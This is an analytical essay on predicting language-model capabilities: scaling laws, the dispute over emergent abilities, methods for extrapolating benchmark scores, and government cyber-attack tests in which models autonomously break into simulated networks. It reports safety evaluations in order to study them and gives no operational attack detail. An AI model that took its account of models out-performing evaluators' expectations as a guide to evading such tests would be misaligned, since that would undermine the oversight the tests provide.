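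The difficulty comes from the worked examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that good bets always win in those examples and bad bets always lose. A model can therefore learn the wrong rule, judging a bet by its outcome, because that rule fits every example. The right and wrong rules give different answers on the test question.

OpenAI's chart shows accuracy falling with size across its earlier models, then rising sharply with GPT-4. OpenAI had not registered a forecast for this task, but anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline. For a dangerous ability, this kind of mistake would be worse than having no forecast, because the risk would have appeared to shrink over several models in a row.

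Researchers had already seen such reversals. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the prize's 11 tasks fell and then recovered once models were large enough. Adding a single worked example to the prompt flattened or reversed the decline on all of them, so the direction of a trend can depend on how the prompt is written. Forecasters also cannot assume that every decline will reverse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes a forecasting task on which more capable models still do worse at the frontier.

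### Forecasting, testing and safety

OpenAI connected these results to safety in its technical report, writing, "We believe that accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety." It said it would refine its methods and register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs begin, whereas it had forecast GPT-4's loss after the run had started.

A year before GPT-4's release, Anthropic researchers had argued that this would be difficult. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022), whose authors included Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, claimed that large models combine predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. Its explanation was that any one task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average over all text changes slowly. The paper also made the weather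 comparison that Amodei later repeated to Patel.

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of jumps in performance from published results. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8 percent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, 80 percent. Versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, but the full model scored 60 percent. A Google model's success rate on programming problems rose from 6 to 13 percent when its size doubled, after very little improvement over the previous hundredfold increase. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from how people score the tasks. Ganguli and colleagues' impression was that they occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

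Forecasters also have to name an ability before they can predict it, so they will miss abilities nobody thinks to test. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants in Florida and asked whether each person would reoffend. They chose the task because they believed no one should use a language model for it. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 percent of the time, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Forecasters would probably not have thought to list this ability.

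Ganguli and colleagues thought the combination was dangerous because it gives companies a reason to build models faster than anyone can anticipate the consequences. Scaling laws "de-risk" investment, in their phrase, since a company can expect a fairly reliable return, but they are little help in predicting specific harms. Most of the policies they recommended involve examining models more closely and do not depend on forecasts. They wanted developers to search for harmful behaviour by attacking their own models, known as red teaming, and funders to pay for better evaluation tools. They asked governments to support independent auditing and to give academics enough computing power to study large models. They also called for research into abrupt jumps, including whether any early indicator precedes them.

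OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 followed this pattern. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings to train it to refuse more requests, such as those about making dangerous chemicals. OpenAI published no forecast of what those experts would find. It forecast only useful abilities, such as writing short Python functions, which is very different from breaking into a computer network.

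The forecasts are still good evidence for the narrower claim that a careful developer can predict loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute, and one measure of a practical skill across a factor of 1,000. But they come from one company and one family of models, and the company published them only after it knew how they had turned out. A company whose forecasts had failed could have left them out, though OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the miss on the easy problems.

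### What developers have published since

OpenAI hoped that registering predictions would become a common goal in the field, but leading developers have published few such predictions for their 2025 and 2026 models. Meta did forecast benchmark scores for Llama 3, a 2024 model, using a two-step method. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes that method.

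We have only OpenAI's word that GPT-4.5, its largest model when it was released in February 2025, performed as predicted. In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), Chen said that OpenAI had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models and that the result was on trend, but he gave no figures. The public was less impressed; according to tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the launch video drew attention to how small the improvements over GPT-4o were, and OpenAI announced the model's retirement a month and a half later. *GPT 4.5*, notes on an OpenAI video about the training run, quotes a team member saying that test loss is predictable and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "mysterious ways".

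OpenAI disclosed much more in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The test text again came from OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that loss on this text fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend by date would have badly underestimated how much loss fell in 2026.

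That does not contradict the scaling law, which relates loss to compute rather than time, but the published chart cannot confirm the law either. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the disclosure as rare and wished for the same plot against training compute.

In December, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Models with similar losses can therefore differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves are also not directly comparable, because Anthropic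 splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

The same post quotes Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" once OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. "I don’t know what those capabilities will be", Pachocki added, and OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they would not cross until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring their models.

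## The dispute over emergent abilities

Pachocki's admission is part of a debate that began in 2022 over whether language models gain some abilities so suddenly that researchers cannot predict them from smaller models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a chart of performance against training compute, the line for such a task stays flat near chance and then climbs. Anyone extrapolating from the flat part would wrongly predict that larger models will never gain the ability.

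If a dangerous skill can appear in full in the next larger model, a company learns little about that risk by testing a small model and finding nothing. But if the jump comes only from how testers score the skill, a better scoring method might show it developing before then.

### Evidence for sudden jumps

One of the jumps that Ganguli and colleagues had described was in GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic, and it began at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. LaMDA, a Google model family, began to improve sharply on similar problems only at 10^23 FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

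Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took far more compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. That change proved unnecessary when Google's PaLM beat chance without it, at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and 540 billion parameters.

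Some techniques also work only on models above a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. Training models to follow written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but it helped at 68 billion parameters. A researcher who tried either technique only on small models would have had good reason to give up on it.

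Wei and colleagues thought that the scale at which an ability emerges can vary between models. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) hardly did. They suggested that PaLM's better training data, which included more computer code, might explain the result, but they did not confirm this because testing every difference between the models would have cost too much.

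### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three researchers at Stanford, wrote the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that models improve smoothly and that researchers create the jumps by choosing harsh metrics. Their argument starts from the scaling law. If the loss on each token falls smoothly, the probability p of getting that token right rises smoothly, since p = exp(−loss). But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right, and the probability of getting all k tokens of an answer right is roughly p^k.

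Suppose the answer has ten tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from the first row to the second removes three of the model's five errors but raises its score by only 11 percentage points, while going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors and raises the score by about 80 points. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the model in the first row would score zero about nine times out of ten, and a chart would then show no ability.

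The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they are not, but found that the approximation reproduced the shape of the published curves. They then tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, performance improved steadily with model size instead of jumping. When they kept the right-or-wrong scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^k predicts. However, they had only four model sizes to test, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so they could have missed a jump between those two sizes.

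They also checked which scores produced the jumps in BIG-Bench. Two scores accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed cases: exact string match, which requires every character to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives one point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. That figure would be weak evidence if nearly every task used those two scores, but BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. More convincingly, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by scoring them harshly.

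Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was already falling while the usual scores stayed near chance. But they could not predict from the falling loss at what scale the scores would rise sharply. They thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to pick a category.

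Stanford HAI reported the mirage result as a reason to "put that particular concern about AI to bed", meaning the fear that larger models will develop unpredictable new abilities. That claim went further than the experiments supported, because the team had rescored answers from existing models and had not predicted when a future model would pass a test. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

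### Why wrong answers spoil the forecast

Schaeffer returned to the problem a year later with a larger group, which included Miranda and Koyejo, and reached a less reassuring result. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score. They used five families of models and 12 benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the result tracked training compute at every stage. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the stages went as follows:

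1. The model assigns a log-likelihood, the logarithm of a probability, to the right answer. For about 90 percent of the questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with compute.
2. The tester converts the logarithm into an ordinary probability. The order of the models stays the same, so the rank correlation does too.
3. The tester divides that probability by the total for all the listed options, which gives the right answer's share. Now only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75.
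4. The tester gives one point if the right answer has the largest share and zero if it does not. The correlations fell further.

Most of the predictability is lost at the third stage, where the probabilities of the wrong options enter the calculation. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.25. A larger model gives them 0.40 and 0.45. The larger model gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did, as we would expect from a scaling law, but it now gets the question wrong.

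Larger models often assign higher probability to both the right answer and the wrong ones, because learning what a sensible answer looks like can also make plausible mistakes more likely. The group found that the two probabilities usually rise together, but for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

Using more questions does not solve the problem. Random errors often cancel in an average, but moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if a wrong option overtakes the right one or drops behind it. A forecaster would therefore need to know how many questions have one strong rival answer. The average probability of wrong answers does not contain that information, and neither does pretraining loss, which depends only on the probability of the token that came next.

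The second paper also weakens a remedy from the first. Switching to the Brier score removed some jumps but did little to restore the link between scores and compute, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, and their explanation covers only multiple-choice tests, not open-ended tasks such as writing a program or breaking into a network.

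### Loss, luck and fine-tuning

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. They compared models with the same architecture and training text but different sizes and lengths of training. Models with equal loss performed about equally well on downstream tasks. On some benchmarks, including MMLU, performance stayed at chance until loss fell below a certain level, then began to improve. The threshold remained when they measured the probability of the right answer or the Brier score instead of accuracy.

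This helps explain why a smaller, better-trained model can have an ability that a larger one lacks. It also suggests a way to forecast abilities, since loss is the quantity developers can predict best. But a forecaster must know the loss at which an ability appears, and for a new ability nobody knows that until some model has reached that loss. Du and colleagues also held the training recipe constant, but reinforcement learning after pretraining can give two models with similar losses very different abilities, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

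Chance may also affect whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and other random details of training. In experiments on addition, the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned the task and those that had not. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the right answer, which the researchers used to rule out an effect of harsh scoring. The average over many runs could therefore improve smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once could not use that average to predict whether the model will have the ability.

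Another explanation is that many separate jumps come from one skill. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, forecasters could track the growth of in-context learning instead of guessing at hundreds of thresholds.

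Fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task) can make an ability appear in much smaller models. In Wei and colleagues' list of cases, GPT-3 needed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute to add four- and five-digit numbers from a prompt alone. LaMDA models fine-tuned to write down their intermediate working began to benefit from doing so on eight-digit addition at 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP, about 3,500 times less. The two model families differ in other ways, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the effect of fine-tuning.

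Snell, Wallace and colleagues turned this into a forecasting method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of task data and found that with more data, the ability appeared in weaker models. They used the size of that shift to estimate how capable a model would need to be to show the ability without fine-tuning. In some cases the estimates were accurate for models with up to four times as much compute. For a safety team, a small model that learns a dangerous task from a few examples is a warning that its larger successors may be able to do the task without fine-tuning. The method still requires the team to guess the task in advance and collect examples of it.

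### Abilities that get worse first

On some tasks, performance gets worse with scale rather than staying flat. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with common falsehoods. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely than small ones to repeat the falsehoods, presumably because they had learned more of what people write. On a multiple-choice version, Gopher stayed near chance until its largest size, 280 billion parameters, where it scored more than 20 points above chance.

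The Inverse Scaling Prize, the competition that produced the hindsight-neglect task, collected tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, the model has to finish a famous saying with an unusual word given in the instructions, but larger models more often wrote the familiar ending. Memorising text better lowers loss, but it made these models worse at following the instruction. As with hindsight neglect, the decline on about half of the prize's tasks reversed in still larger models.

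Some of the flat lines may hide a decline of this kind. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted the questions in a benchmark by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. The overall score stayed flat while these trends offset each other, then rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve again. A forecaster who looked only at the overall score would have missed these changes in the smaller models.

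### Whole tasks and the Zero Energy test

Partial credit tells us less when the harm depends on finishing. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to steal a company's data has not stolen it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes a similar objection about arithmetic. If the right answer is 9,412, a model that writes 2,412 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. The work on U-shaped scaling found that partial-credit scores correlated poorly with exact answers on a word-unscrambling task. The relationship was too noisy to convert even a perfect forecast of the partial-credit score into a forecast of the exact-answer score.

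The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network called The Last Ones. According to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April 2026 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, a model averaging 16 steps would finish about one attempt in five. But no model before Mythos Preview had finished, so some steps were probably much harder than others. The average was still useful as a warning, since a model that gets halfway deserves more concern than one that fails at once, but the institute could not use it to predict which model would finish first.

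A harder test gave a much sharper result that December. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The institute had spent five months building the test range. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

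Going from failing every attempt to succeeding every time looks like emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it. The test shows that the two Astra models can break into a fairly well-defended network without human help, at least under the test's conditions. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The models also formed and tested their own hypotheses about the network's weaknesses, a behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges.

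The result is much weaker evidence that the underlying skill jumped. It counts only complete break-ins, so a model that nearly succeeded gets the same zero as one that got nowhere. With a modest number of attempts, luck also matters a lot. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt would fail 12 times in a row 28 percent of the time. The same scoring also hides progress among models that always succeed. Both Astra models have perfect records, but the median time for a successful run fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4 and the median cost from $429 to $168.

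Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra found large but more gradual gains. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent. On separate challenges involving real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 percent at the easy level and from 17 to 39 percent at the hard level. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Gains of that size could produce the Zero Energy result if a break-in requires many successes in a row.

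GPT-5.6 Sol might also have been capable of more than it showed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes the institute's caveat that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The same model's score on a set of puzzle games had already tripled when OpenAI changed the setup to let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

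Zero Energy offers even less evidence about scaling laws, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of any of the three models. Without those figures, nobody can plot the models on a scaling curve or tell whether the new ability came from a larger pretraining run, better data, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning during the test. GPT-5.6 Sol also belongs to a cheaper line of models than the Astras, so the comparison involves a change of product line as well as a change of generation.

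Nor would a smoother score have been enough to predict the timing. The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, which increases more gradually than a pass-or-fail result. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

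## Attempts to predict benchmark scores from small models

The AI Security Institute extended a trend over calendar time. A developer planning an expensive training run can instead train a series of small models, test them, and extrapolate their benchmark scores to the size it wants to build. Several groups have checked how well this works since 2024. Their errors were often only a point or two when they forecast an average score and kept the training recipe fixed. Similar methods have sometimes failed badly for a single task, or for a model built with a different recipe.

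### From compute to loss to accuracy

The usual method has two steps. The developer fits a scaling law that gives loss as a function of training compute, then fits a second curve that converts loss into accuracy. The loss can be the model's average error on ordinary text, or it can be specific to the test, such as the negative log-likelihood of the right answers. The second curve is usually a sigmoid, which has the shape of an S:

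accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score a model would get by guessing, and a + b is the highest score the curve allows. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and a + b, and k sets how steep the curve is there.

Suppose a four-option test has b = 0.25, a = 0.70, k = 10 and L₀ = 0.9 (these numbers are invented). A small model with a loss of 1.3 scores 26 percent, barely better than guessing. If the first step predicts a loss of 0.80 for the large model, the second step predicts a score of 76 percent. But if the loss turns out to be 0.85, the score will be only 69 percent, so an error of 0.05 in the loss causes an error of almost 8 points in the score. Near the top of the curve, where the loss is about 0.5, the same error would change the score by less than 1 point. A forecaster whose models are all at the bottom of the curve also has very little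 information for estimating k and L₀.

Meta used this method for Llama 3. According to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski and colleagues at Apple), Meta first related training compute to the log-likelihood of the correct choice, then used a sigmoid to forecast scores on multiple-choice tests. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues applied the same two steps to OLMo, a family of openly released models, in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained a "ladder" of small models and extended its trend to a larger target model. The ladder method suits tests in which a model ranks a fixed list of answers. A programming problem has no such list, so it is not obvious which loss should link compute to the score.

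*Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method on 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using an exponential instead of a sigmoid for the second curve. It predicted the loss of its largest model from experiments that used about 300 times less compute. It also predicted that model's average error rate on 17 tests to within 1 percentage point, from experiments that used 20 times less compute. The error rate prediction took about 1,000 hours of GPU time, compared with 100 for the loss prediction, because it needed a larger model in the fit.

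Gadre and colleagues chose those 17 tests from a set of 46, keeping a test only if at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by 10 points. This sensibly avoided fitting noise, but it excluded every test that small models fail, including MMLU. For safety, those are the tests we would most like to forecast. Gadre and colleagues also warned that errors on individual tasks can be difficult to predict, even when the average error is predictable.

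### How often a single task is predictable

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the same experiments one test at a time and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the 46 tests (39 percent). On the other 28, as the loss improved, accuracy fell, changed direction, rose too noisily to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

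They sorted the charts by judgement rather than a numerical rule. A test counted as predictable if performance increased "without too much variation around the trend". They argued that researchers might disagree about formal criteria too, but a stricter or more lenient reader could have arrived at a different percentage. The models were also small, and some of the tests with flat or noisy results might show a clear trend in larger ones. The percentage is best read as evidence that irregular scaling is common on well-known tests, not as the chance that any given forecast will succeed.

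Other results from Lourie and colleagues are more worrying for a forecaster, because seemingly minor changes altered the trends. One such change was to the validation set, the text on which researchers measure loss. The researchers compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models improved sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models improved sooner when it was measured on code.

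The models and their test scores were the same in both comparisons. A probable explanation is that RedPajama contains a lot of code while C4 is mostly web prose, so a model trained on C4 can predict code poorly and still answer questions about a story well. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot use a loss curve to compare two training collections without knowing how the choice of validation text affects the result.

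Changes to the test had similar effects. Ten of the tests also appeared in DataDecide, a separate set of experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters, and three of them showed different trends there. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell with scale in the experiments by Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in DataDecide. The two projects used different model designs and prompts, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models' losses were too close together for one to be visible. Lourie and colleagues had to leave out another test because the software that Gadre and colleagues used had marked the wrong answers as correct.

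A new model recipe can cause much larger errors. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a law to versions of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and tested it on five other models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which took about five times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, the errors were about 3 points or less on arithmetic, common sense and translation. But Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher on common sense than the law predicted, although it had used less compute than either model in the fit. The law overestimated the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 by about 10 points on the same tasks, so no single correction for the Gemma family would have fixed both forecasts.

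### Forecasting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the middle step causes some of the trouble, because an error in the loss forecast grows when the second curve converts it into a score. They dropped that step and fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. Their formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's coding performance, but it uses the logarithm of overall accuracy instead of averaging logarithms over separate problems, so it predicts the accuracy that developers publish.

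The study included 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. The law was tested by fitting it to models trained with at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicting the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7 percent of the score. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at half a point. It was 5.6 points on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems that a model has to work through. The largest error relative to the score, 13 percent, was on a set of programming problems.

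Krajewski and colleagues also tried the two-step method on their own models. With a sigmoid, its average relative error was 6.4 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for the direct law. They describe the 2.0 percent as an average over all the benchmarks, but elsewhere they report an average of 4.7 percent for the same law over the same benchmarks. The direct law's error on the six multiple-choice benchmarks alone averages about 1.9 percent, which suggests that the comparison mostly reflects the easier tests. The direct law may well be better, but probably by less than the comparison implies. The results also show that a close fit to small models is a poor guide to a forecast's quality. On ARC Challenge, the two-step sigmoid fit the small models better than one of the direct curves did but predicted the large ones poorly.

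Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to models that had beaten chance by at least 5 points, and found that forecasts could be unreliable below a compute threshold that varied by task. They kept the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20. When they let it vary, using a formula like Chinchilla's, the average error on held-out models rose to 6.4 percent. They tested only pretrained models and note that later training could change the scores.

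In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network instead of a formula to predict how a language model's accuracy will change as its training continues. The network learned from 144 training runs, each tested on 66 tasks, so it could pick up declines and plateaus that a sigmoid cannot represent. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid fits, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the model's true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have.

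However, the network solves an easier problem than predicting a large model's scores from small models. It forecasts the last 80 percent of a training run from the first 20 percent, so the developer has already chosen the model's size and paid for a fifth of the training. Most of the improvement came from using the run's accuracy history as an input. A safety team could still use such a forecast to decide whether to tighten security before a run finishes. The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained 77.6 percent. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the sigmoids. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, in which a model picks from given answers.

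Another approach also predicts scores through an intermediate measure, but uses one closer to the task than loss. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well each model predicted each next token in solutions written by an expert. They recorded, for example, how highly the model ranked the expert's token and how uncertain the model was, and gave some tokens more weight than others. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the next step when given the earlier ones, so these measures can improve while accuracy is still at chance. The expert solutions in these experiments came from other AI models, but the method would also work with human solutions.

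Patel and colleagues used these measures to forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's final scores on ten tests from results about an eighteenth of the way through training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, the measures gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, and on one of the others they missed by 6.9 points while a simple curve in compute was almost exactly right. In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models on difficult problems in science, mathematics and programming. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, while a ranking by loss on web text had a correlation of only 0.36.

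### Why the results differ

These studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because they forecast different things over different distances.

| Study | Forecast | Distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tests | 20 times the compute | Within 1 point |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 12 separate tests | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
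| Hu and colleagues | 66 separate tests | Last 80 percent of the same run | 2.0 points on average |
| Patel and colleagues | 10 separate tests | 18 times the compute, same run | 2.4 points on average |
| Montgomery and colleagues | Averages for 3 kinds of task | Mostly other model families | Up to 26 points |

Averaging explains how Gadre and colleagues could make accurate forecasts from data in which Lourie and colleagues found mostly disorder. If the forecasts for 17 tests each missed by about 6 points, and the errors were unrelated, the forecast for the average would miss by only about 1.5 points. The 17 tests included CommonsenseQA, whose irregular curve did not prevent an accurate forecast of the average. A company can rely on this cancellation to predict whether its next model will be better overall, but a safety team cannot rely on it to predict one dangerous ability.

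The recipe matters at least as much. The four studies with small errors either kept the recipe fixed or followed a run that was already under way. The 26-point error occurred when researchers extended the forecast to another company's model. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that the errors of sigmoid fits were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. Developers deliberately change their recipes between generations to make the next model better than the old trend predicts.

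The benchmark forecasts in the table also extrapolated over short distances, none more than a factor of 20 in compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a factor of 10,000. Scores that have already begun to improve will often continue in the same way over such a short range. The forecasts therefore don't establish that the same curves would hold over a factor of 1,000, or that they would predict an ability that the small models show no sign of.

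Some of the irregularity in benchmark trends may come from poorly tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a scaling law for loss. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones, and few researchers try so many combinations. Better tuning might therefore make some benchmark trends more regular too, but the experiment did not test that.

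Like the work of Du and colleagues, the same paper links equal loss to equal capabilities, but only for models pretrained on the same data. This condition is hard to meet when the models being compared come from different companies.

### Forecasts from existing models

Training a series of small models of increasing size is expensive, and outsiders usually cannot repeat a company's training recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors account for most of the differences in their scores. Ruan and colleagues assumed that these factors grow with compute in every family of models, but that some families convert compute into capability more efficiently than others. This let them fit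 one scaling law across families. They found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid, which could be predicted from the scores of weaker models.

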